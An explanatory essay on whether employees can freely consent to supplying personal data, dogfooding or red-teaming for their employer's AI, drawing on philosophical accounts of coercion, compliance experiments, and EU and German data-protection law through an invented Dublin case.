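# Can employees freely consent to testing, red-teaming or supplying data for their employer's AI?

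## What do employers ask of their staff, and where does consent come in?

Companies that build AI need data to train their models and people to test them before release. They buy some of this from outside and get some from their own employees. A manager may ask an engineer for a recording of her voice. Software on her work computer may log her clicks, or she may spend a week using an unfinished chatbot and reporting what goes wrong. Companies in other industries can make the same requests when they build their own AI tools.

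An employee often has to sign a form, and the company then treats the matter as settled. Consent here means a person's agreement to something that would otherwise wrong them or be unlawful. A surgeon who operates without it commits an assault. Similarly, an employee's consent should make it permissible for the company to collect images of her face or her chat history. But the people asking also have power over her pay and prospects, so she may agree to something she would have refused a stranger. Lawyers, research ethicists and philosophers have each developed standards for when such agreement counts as consent.

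### Four kinds of request

Some employers ask staff for personal material, such as faces, voices and documents, which employees at least know they are handing over. xAI, which Elon Musk founded to build the chatbot Grok, asked more than 200 employees to let it record their faces while they talked with colleagues, according to Victor Tangermann's *Leaked Documents Show xAI Employees Were Alarmed*. It also promised employees $420 for their tax data, according to *xAI Delays Payment for Employee Tax Data Used in Grok AI Training* (2026), an entry in the OECD's online monitor of AI incidents.

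Companies also collect material by recording employees' chats, keystrokes and screens as they work, so employees supply it just by doing their jobs. Eva Roytburg's *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook, was installing software on its US employees' work computers to capture keystrokes, clicks and some screenshots for AI training. By mid-September Meta had suspended the programme after staff protests and an internal leak, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

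Companies also ask for labour. Dogfooding means using an employer's unreleased product in one's own work or life to test it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives new features of its programming tool Claude Code to its own employees first and releases to customers only those that staff keep using, as the software developer Simon Willison noted on his weblog. Red-teaming means trying to make a system produce harmful or forbidden output so that its faults can be fixed. A red-teamer might coax a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, or into encouraging a user who talks about suicide. Both kinds of work are called testing, but red-teaming can be nasty in a way that trying out a new software menu is not.

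The remaining requests are for usage logs and survey answers, which provide evidence about the models themselves. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how they used Claude, interviewed 53 of them at length, and studied the company's internal Claude Code usage data. Like test images, this material is evaluation data, which a company uses to measure a model, whereas training data changes the model. The difference matters to the person who supplies a picture, because it can be removed from a test set but not easily from a model that has already trained on it.

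These kinds overlap. An engineer who dogfoods Claude Code is doing work, but by sticking with a feature or giving up on it, she also provides the evidence Anthropic uses to decide whether to release it. Sorting them is still useful because the employee gives up something different in each. Dogfooding takes her time and perhaps some patience. When she lets her employers record her face, she gives up some control over her likeness, and when they survey her, they ask her to be candid with them.

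### Why companies turn to their own staff

One reason to have employees do the testing is secrecy. A company that shows an unreleased model to outside testers risks showing it to competitors, whereas employees have usually signed confidentiality terms already. In March 2026, Anthropic mistakenly included a debugging file in a routine update of Claude Code, and the file led to an archive of nearly 2,000 source files and 500,000 lines of code. Copies were all over the code-sharing site GitHub within hours, and competitors had a detailed roadmap of unreleased features, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The leak is evidence that secrecy matters a lot to such a company, but weaker evidence that in-house testing protects it, since the mistake was made in-house.

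Staff are also easy to reach. Anthropic recruited for its survey through internal communication channels and by approaching employees directly, which requires no recruiting agency or contract. Employees already have accounts on the right systems, and many can describe faults in terms that the people fixing them will understand. This is convenient for a company in a hurry to release a product, but the convenience is also part of the reason to worry, because a request that takes a manager one message is easy to make without thinking much about how employees will receive it.

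Companies also lack examples of ordinary office work. They are now trying to build agents, AI systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves, and for this they want records of how people get through a working day. The public internet has plenty of finished documents but little of the clicking, asking around and false starts that went into them. 科创板日报's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese business-news report on the trade in such records, gives the example of a support ticket for an employee who cannot log in to a website. Engineers discuss the cause on Slack, the workplace chat service, someone emails the solution, and GitHub holds the code change. Together, the four records give an agent a complete example of a routine repair. A Meta spokesperson gave Roytburg a similar reason for recording staff, saying that the company's models need "real examples of how people actually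 use" computers.

The prices offered suggest that demand for companies' internal data is real. Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, offered up to $300,000 for the internal chats, files and meeting transcripts of Warmly, a start-up that had announced its sale to another company eight days earlier. Warmly's founder turned down that offer and several like it, 科创板日报 reported. In emails reviewed by WIRED, brokers mentioned one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million for a company's files, and one raised the possibility of $2 million, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The brokers also described public data as exhausted. They have a reason to say so because they make their living selling private data, and their emailed offers don't show that any sales took place.

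The sale of Spirit Airlines' records is better evidence, because a court approved it. Suzanne Smalley (2026) reported in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* that Google agreed to pay $10 million for a dataset that includes an estimated 100 million emails and half a billion Microsoft Teams messages. That is less than two cents a message, and the seller was the bankrupt airline, not the people who wrote them.

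A company that wants this sort of material can therefore pay a broker or the estate of a failed business. It can also pay contractors. Roytburg also mentions reports from January 2026 that OpenAI was asking outside workers to upload real spreadsheets and presentations from their previous jobs, after removing anything confidential. Or the company can use its own employees, who produce new examples every day on computers it owns.

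### Consent to a job and consent to the rest

An employee who says yes to her employer may be agreeing to any of four things, and much of the confusion about workplace consent comes from failing to distinguish between them.

- Consent to the job: she agrees to work for this company, for pay and largely under its direction.
- Consent to a task: she agrees to do a particular piece of work, such as a day of red-teaming.
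- Consent to the use of her data: she agrees that the company may collect information about her, or material such as her photographs, and use it for a stated purpose.
- Consent to being a research participant: she agrees that someone may study her, by interviewing her, say, or by analysing how she behaves with a tool.

Signing an employment contract gives consent to the job. Does it bring the rest along with it?

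Agreeing to a job often means agreeing to the tasks that come with it. Contracts rarely list every duty. They name a role, and the employee accepts that her manager will fill in the details, so a software tester's manager doesn't need special permission to give her a new feature to test. But a role has limits. Suppose a payroll clerk is told to spend her Thursday afternoons provoking the company's chatbot into describing self-harm. She could fairly reply that she never agreed to this. If the company had no chatbot when she joined, she could not have considered the possibility when she signed.

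The gap between accepting a job and consenting to a particular request is wider when the request is for personal data. An employee's contract exchanges her work for pay, which involves some use of her data. The company needs her bank details to pay her, but it doesn't need twenty pictures of her face. Those photographs stay in the test set even after she resigns, until somebody deletes them. In an extreme case, Spirit's staff had agreed to work for an airline that shut down in May 2026. Afterwards, when they could no longer resign, the company announced that it would sell their data to Google for AI training.

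The flight attendants' union challenged the sale in court, then withdrew its objection in November after Google agreed to exclude health records, drug-test results and some other files, and to remove identifying details from the rest. If anonymising the files worked perfectly, each person's consent might matter less. Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, doubted that it could remove the privacy problems entirely, in a WIRED interview that the center excerpted under the title *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*. The center, a US advocacy group, had filed a brief supporting the union.

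The law varies by place, and in some parts of the United States an employer may not need the employee's agreement at all. Joe Wilkins (2026), in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*, reports on Mary Fosse, a Washington state legislator who is sponsoring a bill on the subject. She says that state law lets employers treat their workers' emails and Slack messages "essentially like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs". If Fosse is right, a worker there who never agreed to such a sale has no legal complaint about it. She may still have a moral one, because an act that is lawful without her consent can wrong her without it.

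Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation needs a lawful ground to handle anyone's personal data. A current dispute concerns whether people provide that ground by signing up for work. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier, a platform on which Scale AI engages freelancers to help train AI systems. According to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026), the complaints concern identity checks and screen monitoring, and noyb disputes that Scale AI has lawful grounds for what it collects. Scale AI rejects the allegations and says that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. No regulator has found any wrongdoing. Because these workers are freelancers, the case will not decide what an employer may do with its staff, but an employer could also argue that its staff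 accepted disclosed terms when they took the job.

Being studied is different again. An engineer at Anthropic who uses Claude to fix a bug is doing the job she is paid for. When a colleague interviews her about that work, the interview produces findings about her as well as the software. In the 2025 study, engineers talked about losing skills through lack of practice, and one expected that AI would eventually "make me and many others irrelevant". An employee might reasonably want a say in whether her employer gathers and publishes such thoughts, and agreeing to write code for a living does not give her one.

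The same person can feel differently about each of the four. She might like her job, enjoy breaking the new model and readily fill in the survey, but still not want her face in a test set. Her colleague may not mind the photographs but dread the interview.

### Twenty photographs in Dublin

An invented case will make the later arguments more concrete. A manager in Dublin asks her team, in a shared channel, to upload twenty photographs of their own faces to test an image model. The form is marked "voluntary", but the manager can see who has uploaded.

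Dublin is in the European Union, so the GDPR applies. The photographs are personal material that people hand over on purpose, and they are evaluation data because the company wants to test a model with them, not train one. Finding and uploading twenty pictures is a small task, but consent to the use of the data matters most. The team also become research participants if the company asks them how they feel about the resulting pictures of themselves, because it is then studying them and not only how well the model handles different faces.

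Coercion or undue influence could undermine their agreement. Coercion means getting agreement by threatening to make someone worse off than they are entitled to be. The manager would be coercing her team if she wrote that anyone who failed to upload would lose a bonus they had already earned, but she has made no such threat. Undue influence means getting agreement without a threat, through authority or an offer that distorts judgment. She has made no offer, but the influence of her authority is harder to rule out because she is asking people who report to her. If seven members of a team of eight have uploaded, she knows the eighth person's answer. This could affect people's decisions only if they knew or suspected that she can see the list, but most people would suspect it.

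## When is agreement to an employer's request free?

Niamh, the eighth member of the Dublin team, would rather keep her face out of the test set, but she uploads her twenty photographs two days after everyone else. European data protection law requires consent to be "freely given". US rules on research with human subjects mention coercion and undue influence but define neither, as Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman point out in *Voluntariness of Consent to Research* (2009). Philosophers and bioethicists have proposed their own definitions, which would differ on whether Niamh agreed freely.

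### Threats, and what an employer owes

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Voluntary Consent* (2012) that nobody can explain when and why consent is invalid without making moral judgments. His own test for coercion starts with what the person asking proposes to do if the answer is no. In the version that Millum and Garnett quote in *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive* (2019), A coerces B in a way that invalidates B's consent only if two conditions hold:

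- A proposes to violate B's rights, or to fail in an obligation to B, if B refuses.
- B has no reasonable alternative to accepting.

An armed robber who demands money meets both conditions. A surgeon who tells a man with appendicitis that he will probably die without an operation does not meet both. The man's options are as bad as the robbery victim's, but the surgeon isn't proposing to take away anything she owes him.

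Suppose Niamh's manager says she will block the promotion of anyone who refuses to upload. If the company owes its staff a promotion decision on merit, this is a threat, because Niamh would lose something she is entitled to. If the manager instead says that people who upload can choose their desks in the new office, this is an offer, because nobody is entitled to a particular desk. Employees aren't entitled to a lot of what makes a job pleasant, such as interesting projects or an early finish on Fridays. A manager can hand these out more or less as she likes, so she can put considerable pressure on people without withholding anything she owes them.

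This makes the test hard to apply at work. Two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the request was coercive, because they disagree about what employers owe their staff. Even the threat to Niamh's promotion might not invalidate her consent if she could reasonably accept staying at her present grade. A defender of the test can reply that these are the right things to argue about, and that nobody should accuse the company of coercion before working out what it owed her.

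### Having nowhere else to go

Niamh may feel unable to refuse a request even if her manager threatens nobody. The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti holds that a choice is not voluntary if someone makes it because she has no acceptable alternative, whether or not anyone arranged things that way. In one of her examples, Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. Nobody stops her from leaving, but she stays because she would die on the journey, so she does not stay voluntarily. Wendy lives in a city with a fence she could never cross, so she is not free to leave. She still stays voluntarily, because she stays out of happiness with the city and not because of the fence.

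On this account, whether an employee agrees voluntarily can depend on the job market. Suppose AI companies in Dublin have stopped hiring, and Niamh uploads her photographs because she thinks refusing would put her on the next list of redundancies. If she is right, and unemployment would be bad enough, her choice is not voluntary. If companies were hiring, she might agree to the same request voluntarily. Olsaretti judges what is acceptable by an objective standard, so an employee who agrees because he can't bear to lose a parking space still agrees voluntarily. Like Wendy, a colleague who loves the project and would have uploaded his photographs anyway agrees voluntarily even in a slump.

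On Wertheimer's test, a slump in the job market would not be coercion by itself, because the manager has made no threat. But it could make a threat coercive when it otherwise would not be. If a manager threatens to sack an engineer for refusing a request, she has a reasonable alternative if she has two other job offers. She may lose that alternative if the slump ends those offers.

The obvious objection to Olsaretti is that a patient who will die within a day without an operation has no acceptable alternative, but can surely give valid consent to it. *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements* treats this case as a decisive counterexample to the idea that a lack of acceptable alternatives is enough by itself to undermine consent. Olsaretti can accept that the patient's consent is valid and still say that his choice is not voluntary, since her concern was with the claim that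 market bargains are just because people enter them voluntarily. The reply works, but it makes her account less useful for deciding whether a company may use Niamh's pictures. If consent can be valid without being voluntary, showing that Niamh had no acceptable alternative doesn't settle whether her consent was valid.

### A manager who intends no pressure

Appelbaum and colleagues, drawing on the law of informed consent, argue that a decision is involuntary only if an external, intentional and illegitimate influence caused it. Fear and confusion do not count, because they come from inside the person. In one case they cite, the US Supreme Court upheld the confession of a man who said that hallucinated voices had told him to confess, since he offered no evidence that the police had coerced him. With rare exceptions, circumstances such as poverty or workplace culture do not count either, because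 nobody is using them to influence the decision.

Whether an influence is legitimate depends on who exerts it. A wife may tell her husband that she will leave unless he gets help for his drinking by joining a treatment study, but his doctor may not threaten to stop treating him unless he joins, because the doctor has a duty to look after him. If the husband had already decided to join, even an improper threat would not make his consent involuntary, although the threat would still be wrong.

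So if Niamh uploads because she privately fears for her promotion, and her manager never meant to frighten anyone, her consent is voluntary. It might not be if the manager had left the list of uploaders visible because she knew people hate to be last. That would be a deliberate attempt to influence them, and the question would then be whether the manager had any right to make it. Appelbaum and colleagues warn that such influence is easier to exert and harder to detect in hierarchical organisations.

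They give Niamh's fear some weight. A patient may wrongly believe that his doctor will be angry if he turns down a study. His consent may be legally sound, but it rests on a mistake, and they suggest that investigators look for such mistakes and correct them first. Niamh's manager could do the same by telling her team that refusing will not affect anyone's prospects.

But Niamh may not be mistaken. Her manager may sincerely intend no pressure and still remember, when promotions come round, who was helpful. In that case there is no misperception to correct or intention to condemn. This seems to be the account's weak spot when the person asking is an employer, since a manager can favour helpful people without deciding to.

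Appelbaum and colleagues interviewed 88 people taking part in clinical trials, including a man whose boss had suggested that he join a treatment study for substance abuse. He rated both the importance of this pressure and its unfairness at five on a ten-point scale. He said that half his motivation was to please his boss and half was his own, and that he was extremely pleased to be in the study. It is hard to say whether the suggestion caused his decision, and a company with a signed form usually knows much less about its employees' reasons than the interviewers knew about his.

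In *The concept of voluntary consent*, Nelson, Beauchamp and colleagues (2011) define an act as voluntary if the person does it intentionally and is substantially free from controlling influences. Legitimacy plays no part in their definition. Whether a constraining situation undermines voluntariness depends on the circumstances and on the person's psychological capacities. Niamh's unspoken fear could therefore make her consent involuntary if it is strong enough to control her, while a less fearful colleague could read the same message and consent voluntarily. They also propose a questionnaire to measure how much control people feel they had over a decision. An employer could use something similar, though staff would need to trust that their answers were anonymous.

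*Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research* raises a difficulty for this approach. The idea of a controlling influence helps a clinician decide whether a patient has the capacity to choose, but circumstances can also put pressure on someone who is fully in control of herself. Niamh, for example, may have calmly worked out that uploading is the safer course.

*When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* treats how hard an influence is to resist as an imperfect proxy for illegitimate control. Some influences, such as a wonderful job offer, can be very hard to resist and still not undermine consent. Others are improper even though a particular person could easily have resisted them.

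The approach of Appelbaum and colleagues is most useful to an employer for judging whether a manager has done something wrong. It is less useful for judging whether Niamh's yes reflects what she wants, where her fears and alternatives matter a great deal.

### Does money make it worse?

Suppose the company offers €200 for the photographs. The offer can't be coercive by Wertheimer's test, because Niamh still has everything she is entitled to if she turns the money down. *Payment in challenge studies*, which is about research that deliberately infects volunteers, argues similarly that payment leaves people better off in one way and that they can still decline to take part.

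In a 2012 survey of people who run or review research, cited by Millum and Garnett, 65% of respondents agreed that an offer of payment is coercion if it gets people to participate who otherwise would not. By that standard, nearly every wage is coercive. 82% of respondents called an offer coercion when the participants felt that it left them no reasonable alternative.

Millum and Garnett try to explain this disagreement by separating two ideas. They accept Wertheimer's account of the coercion that invalidates consent. They add "coercion as subjection", which leaves consent intact but harms a person by making her serve someone else's purposes. Simplified a little, B is subjected to A's will in doing something if:

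- B does it because it is her only way of avoiding something she finds unacceptable;
- A got her to do it by helping to make it her only way out;
- A's reasons for getting her to do it are not all reasons that also move her.

The paper's main example is a drug trial that offers about $100 to people living on less than a dollar a day. The researchers offer the money to get data, and the participants accept it to feed their children. The money subjects the participants to the researchers' will, but their consent is still valid, and they may be much better off for taking part. By contrast, an American student who accepts $5,000 to catch influenza is usually not subjected to anyone's will, because she could live with the alternative, which might be borrowing more or taking a job she dislikes.

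Most AI engineers are more like the student. xAI promised some of its engineers $420 for their tax data, and they could presumably have got by without the money. An employee's salary is a greater threat to free consent than a payment like this. If Niamh uploads because she would otherwise lose the only job she can get, she is avoiding an unacceptable outcome, and the company has made uploading the way to avoid it.

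Whether this is subjection also depends on what the employee thinks of the project. Millum and Garnett describe dying patients who join a trial with little hope of benefit because they want a cure for others. The researchers want the same thing, so the patients are serving a purpose of their own. An engineer who badly wants the image model to work on faces like hers may be in a similar position, but a payroll clerk who is required to red-team a chatbot probably isn't.

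On this view, cutting the payment does not make it less coercive, because subjection depends on how bad a person's alternative is. Someone desperate enough to do dangerous work for a dollar is no freer than someone who holds out for a hundred. Millum and Garnett conclude that researchers who can't avoid subjecting people should pay them more, to compensate for the harm. *Filthy Lucre or Fitting Offer?*, an editorial on their article, welcomes the higher payments but doesn't share the worry behind them. The debate over how much to pay continues. In *Pursuing Fair and Just Compensation for Research Participants*, Abadie, Anderson and colleagues (2025) complain that many research oversight bodies prefer minimal payment although they have little guidance on what makes an influence "undue".

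Money could also be an undue influence if it clouds people's judgment, but there is little evidence that it does. Appelbaum and colleagues review two studies of hypothetical trials, one of them with pharmacy students, in which larger payments made people more willing to enrol but did not change how risky they thought the trial was. In another study, most members of a jury pool expected a hypothetical offer of $500 to sway other people but not themselves. In experiments that actually paid people with drug problems $10 to $160 for attending follow-up appointments, attendance was better and there was no sign of undue influence.

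When the payment was higher, the pharmacy students were less willing to admit to activities that might have excluded them from the trial. A generous reward may similarly give an employee a reason to hide a problem with the data she supplies, even if it doesn't impair her judgment about risk.

### Would a strict standard void most employment contracts?

Most people work because they need the money, and many have no other job waiting. If a choice made for lack of acceptable alternatives is not voluntary, and valid consent must be voluntary, a great many employment contracts seem void. Appelbaum and colleagues argue similarly against treating circumstances as a bar to consent, because doing so would stop all poor people and every employee of an academic medical centre from deciding for themselves whether to join research.

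The objection overstates how many people would be affected, because people who need a job don't always need this particular one. As Millum and Garnett observe, a person on an acceptable salary who is offered a better-paid job is not forced to take it, even if refusing would be foolish. The same is probably true of most software engineers in an ordinary year, but not of a cleaner who has been out of work for months.

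Voiding the cleaner's contract would be a strange remedy, because she would lose her wages. As with the patient who needs surgery, it is better to let her agreement stand and treat her lack of choice as a reason to improve her pay or her other options. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* adds that nearly all voluntary agreements come with conditions, including some that people would rather reject. An employer may make wages conditional on work without coercing anyone.

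But this doesn't mean an employer may attach any condition it likes. A company can't sensibly pay a tester who refuses to test, but it can easily keep paying an engineer who refuses to supply photographs. So one can demand a higher standard of voluntariness for supplying the photographs than for accepting the contract. The company can meet that standard at little cost by making sure employees can safely refuse.

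### How hard do people find it to refuse?

People may find it hard to refuse a request even when refusing is safe. Sommers and Bohns (2019) tested this in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* with a request they expected people to find intrusive. They were interested in police searches, which US courts allow without a warrant if the person consents voluntarily.

In their first experiment, 203 undergraduates came to a laboratory at a university in the north-eastern United States. The experimenter, another undergraduate in ordinary clothes, asked 103 of them to unlock their phones and hand them over to be taken out of the room to "check for some things". The other 100 sat in the same room and only imagined the request. About 28% of those imagining it thought they would comply, and 14% thought a reasonable person would. Of the 103 who were actually asked, 100 handed over their phones, 56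 of them without hesitation. Those who were asked also reported feeling less free to refuse than those imagining the request expected to feel (3.3 versus 4.1 on a seven-point scale).

In the second experiment, the experimenter tried an obvious remedy by telling half the students that they could refuse without affecting their participation or their pay. Afterwards, 81% of these students said they could have refused without penalty, compared with 30% of those who weren't told. Yet among students who received a real request, 83% of those given the notice complied, compared with 90% of those not given it. The difference was not statistically significant, and the notice did not make the students feel significantly freer. With only about fifty people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it is fairly good evidence against a large one.

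Some participants may have agreed out of deference to the experimenter, though a student in a T-shirt has little authority. Others may have handed over their phones without thinking. Sommers and Bohns also suggest that refusing a direct request is embarrassing, because it implies that the person asking is untrustworthy or has asked for something improper. Telling people about their rights does little to remove that embarrassment.

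Earlier work by Bohns and her colleagues supports the idea that embarrassment matters. They had participants ask more than 14,000 strangers to do things such as lend a phone, tell a lie or vandalise a library book. The participants had little apparent authority, but strangers found it harder to refuse them face to face than people expected. Fewer strangers agreed when the request came by email or on a flyer.

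People outside the laboratory also misjudge how often others comply. In six months of 2006, Los Angeles police asked 16,228 motorists for permission to search their cars, and all but three agreed. Sommers and Bohns asked 99 people online to guess the percentage who agreed, offering a dollar for a nearly exact answer, and the average guess was 65%. A follow-up, *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (2024), varied the type of search, its consequences and the people recruited. Participants who only imagined the request still expected to feel freer to refuse than those who received it felt, and they underestimated how mindlessly people comply. The follow-up makes it less likely that the result depended on one script or one group of students, although it comes from the same two researchers.

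High compliance may not mean that the consent was involuntary, since the students may not have minded much. Sommers and Bohns think that unlikely, partly because 17 students in the second experiment handed over their phones and then said that a reasonable person would have refused. But they concede that their design can't show which group revealed its true preferences. On Wertheimer's test, nobody coerced these students, because nobody threatened them. The results matter much more on Nelson and colleagues' account, in which a strong enough influence can undermine voluntariness without being a threat. Even on that account, a rating of 3.3 out of seven suggests that refusing was difficult but possible.

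Unlike these students, an employee depends for her pay on the person asking and will see that person again, which should make refusal harder. But she may also have days to think, a colleague to consult and a written message to answer, which should make it easier. The students also trusted their university not to harm them, while some employees trust their company much less. So we can't apply the laboratory's 97% to a team in Dublin.

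The misjudgment probably carries over better, because studies have found it with phones, motorists and strangers on the street. A manager who says anyone on her team could have refused is in the same position as the people who only imagined the request, who were badly wrong. She should give little weight to her impression that nobody felt pressured.

The word "voluntary" at the top of the form does not ensure that Niamh's agreement is free. Sommers and Bohns expected that more people would refuse if they could tick a "no" box in private, and planned to test this. They expected a written form to make little difference if the person asking stood over them. Niamh's manager is not in the room, but she can see the uploads arrive, so Niamh's choice may not be private.

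## Why does European law doubt an employee's consent?

Nobody threatened Niamh, so on several of the philosophical accounts she agreed freely when she uploaded her photographs. But if her employer relies on her consent under European data protection law, it has to be able to show that she had a genuine choice, and regulators assume that an employee usually doesn't have one.

Consent is one of six legal bases for using personal data, and a company that can rely on another may not have to ask for it. But the form in Dublin is marked "voluntary", which suggests that the company is relying on her consent. If so, that consent has to meet every part of the legal test.

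### What counts as consent

The test comes from the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016). Under Article 4(11), a person consents by indicating her wishes in a way that is "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". Each of the four adjectives adds a requirement:

- Freely given: she can say no, or change her mind later, without suffering for it.
- Specific: she agrees to a stated purpose, and the company asks again if it wants the data for something else.
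- Informed: she knows at least who will use the data and what for.
- Unambiguous: she makes a statement or does something that clearly signals agreement. Silence is not enough.

Article 7 also requires the company to be able to demonstrate that the employee consented. If the request is part of a longer document, such as an employment contract, she must be able to tell it apart from the rest. She can withdraw consent at any time, as easily as she gave it, and the company must tell her this before she consents. Anyone judging whether she consented freely must take "utmost account" of whether the company made a contract depend on her consent to data processing that the contract didn't require. An employer that hired accountants only if they agreed to supply photographs of their faces for a test set would have trouble showing that they consented freely, because an accountant's job doesn't require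 the photographs.

The regulation opens with recitals, explanatory paragraphs that are not binding but that courts and regulators use to interpret the articles. Under Recital 42, consent is not free if the person has no genuine choice or cannot refuse or withdraw "without detriment". Under Recital 43, consent should not serve as a legal basis where there is a clear imbalance of power between the two sides. Consent is also presumed not to be free if it lumps together several uses of data when the company could have asked about each one separately.

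The strong doubt about employees' consent comes mostly from regulators' guidance. Recital 43 of the GDPR mentions public authorities as the typical powerful party but leaves out employers, whom the European Commission's 2012 draft had also named. Recital 155 allows countries to make rules about when employers may rely on employees' consent, so the lawmakers clearly thought that employers could sometimes rely on it.

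Detriment covers more than punishment. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, wrote in an opinion on websites that charge people who refuse tracking that the fee must not be so high that it effectively stops people from choosing. It added that offering a free version without behavioural advertising would usually make a substantial difference to whether consent was valid. Employees asked for consent by their employer can't go elsewhere as easily as a website's users can.

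### When the request comes from an employer

*Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work* (2017) concluded that "employees are seldom in a position to freely give, refuse or revoke consent", because they depend on the employer. It was issued by the Article 29 Working Party, the regulators' joint advisory group until the European Data Protection Board replaced it in 2018. An employee's consent is invalid if refusing would harm her or might do so. The group thought such harm highly probable at work, especially where an employer tracks someone's behaviour over time. In 2001 it had already said that it was misleading for employers to begin by assuming that consent would make their use of staff data lawful.

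In the opinion, the Article 29 Working Party also rejected the idea that employees consent by leaving default settings unchanged, because consent requires an active expression of will. If an employer installs logging software on work laptops, for example, it can't treat an engineer who never opens the settings menu as having agreed.

The EDPB took the same position in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). It considers employees unlikely to be able to refuse their employer without "the fear or real risk of detrimental effects". It concludes that, for most uses of data at work, consent "cannot and should not" be the legal basis. It accepts consent in exceptional circumstances, where giving or refusing it has no adverse consequences at all.

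Because the Board's wording includes "fear", an employee's fear can be enough to make her consent unfree. By contrast, on the account of Appelbaum and colleagues, Niamh's consent is voluntary if her manager never meant to frighten her. The Board's view covers a manager who sincerely intends no pressure but still remembers who was helpful. The company would have to show that Niamh could safely refuse, and the manager's good intentions would not be enough to show this.

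The EDPB gives one example of an employer obtaining freely given consent. A film crew will be filming in part of an office, and the employer asks everyone who sits there to consent to appearing in the background. Anyone who declines gets an equivalent desk elsewhere in the building until the crew leaves, and faces no penalty.

The employer in this example knows who refused, because those employees move to desks upstairs. So the Board can't think that consent is free only when refusal is secret. Consent seems to be free here because the employer has little reason to mind a refusal. The crew can film the office without any particular person in the background, and moving someone to another desk for a few days causes little disruption.

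Requests for AI data often lack this feature. Suppose one of Niamh's colleagues is the only Black member of the team, and the company wants to know how well its model handles dark skin. Her photographs would be the most useful in the set, so her manager would mind her refusal more than anyone else's, and she would probably know it. Offering her an equivalent desk wouldn't help her much. The company could buy licensed photographs of strangers instead.

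Neither document is binding in the way the regulation is, and a court could disagree with both. But the regulators who wrote them also investigate complaints and issue fines, so an employer that ignores this guidance is taking a risk.

### Germany's signs of free consent

German law gives employers more grounds for relying on consent. Under section 26(2) of the Federal Data Protection Act, anyone judging whether an employee consented freely must consider how dependent she is on the employer and the circumstances in which she agreed. The section lists two signs that she may have agreed freely: she gains a legal or economic advantage, or she and her employer are pursuing the same interests. She must normally consent in writing or electronically, and the employer must tell her in text form what the data are for and that she can withdraw her consent.

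In its explanatory notes to the 2017 bill, the German government cited permission to use company computers privately as an example of an advantage. Its examples of a shared interest were a list of staff birthdays and photographs on the company intranet, because both help people get along at work. The government also mentioned timing, since someone who has not yet signed a contract is usually under more pressure than someone who already has the job.

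If Niamh worked in Berlin, her employer might cite the intranet example, but a picture on the intranet helps colleagues recognise her, while twenty pictures in a test set help the company sell a better image model. She might share that aim if she badly wants the model to work on faces like hers. But if wanting the employer to do well were enough, nearly every employee would share an interest in nearly every request, and the sign would not help us judge whether consent was free.

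A German employer who pays €200 for the photographs can point to the other sign, an economic advantage. But someone who refuses doesn't get the €200, and the Board allows no adverse consequences for refusing. By the test Wertheimer uses to tell an offer from a threat, missing out on the money probably isn't an adverse consequence if she keeps everything she had before. It would be different if the €200 came out of a bonus that staff had come to count on.

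A judgment of the EU's Court of Justice in March 2023 made the legal standing of section 26 less certain. The case, C-34/21, began in the German state of Hesse, where the education ministry streamed lessons to pupils by live video during the pandemic. The ministry sought consent from pupils or their parents but not from the teachers on camera, and a council representing the teachers went to court. Article 88 of the GDPR allows countries to make "more specific rules" about employees' data. The Court held that a national rule does not qualify if it merely repeats the GDPR's general conditions, and that courts must disregard such a rule unless another part of the GDPR supports it.

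The Hessian rule closely resembled section 26(1) of the federal Act, which lets employers use data that they need for the employment relationship, so that subsection is in serious doubt. The Court did not rule on section 26(2), which has a better claim to survive because it adds things that the GDPR lacks, including the two signs and the rules about form. Even if a court set section 26(2) aside, a judge could still consider benefits and shared interests as part of the circumstances in which someone agreed. Whether or not it survives, national law can't make consent valid if it fails the GDPR's own definition. For example, an employee who would lose her promotion by refusing does not consent freely, even if she would get a voucher for agreeing.

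Two German ministries drafted a separate Employee Data Act in October 2024. The governing coalition collapsed a month later, before the draft reached parliament, and section 26(2) stayed as it was.

### Fined for asking

An employer can also break the law by asking for consent that it doesn't need. In 2019 the Greek data protection authority fined the accounting firm PwC €150,000 over its handling of employees' data. PwC had asked staff to consent to processing for ordinary purposes, such as carrying out their employment contracts and running the business.

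According to the law firm Birketts, the decision rested on three grounds. First, consent was the wrong legal basis. Second, PwC had given its staff the false impression that it was relying on their consent. Third, PwC could not demonstrate that it was complying with the law, and had shifted the burden of proof onto its employees by asking them to sign a statement that the data it held were relevant to their jobs. The authority gave PwC three months to correct these failings.

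A company can be punished for asking permission if the form misleads the people who sign it, as PwC's did. An employee who thinks her employer is relying on her consent will also think she can stop the processing by withdrawing it. But if a PwC employee had withdrawn her consent, the firm would still have held her bank details and would still have had to report her pay to the tax office.

The fine was small for a large accounting firm, and far below the 4% of global revenue that regulators can impose. The case also concerned routine personnel records, so it doesn't settle whether an employee can ever consent to something optional, such as supplying photographs. Birketts notes that employers may still use consent if they can show that a person was free to refuse. For an AI company, the decision matters most when the company would collect the data even if staff refused. Asking for consent then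 gives staff the false impression that they have a choice, in addition to any other problems with the collection.

### "Contributors agree to it"

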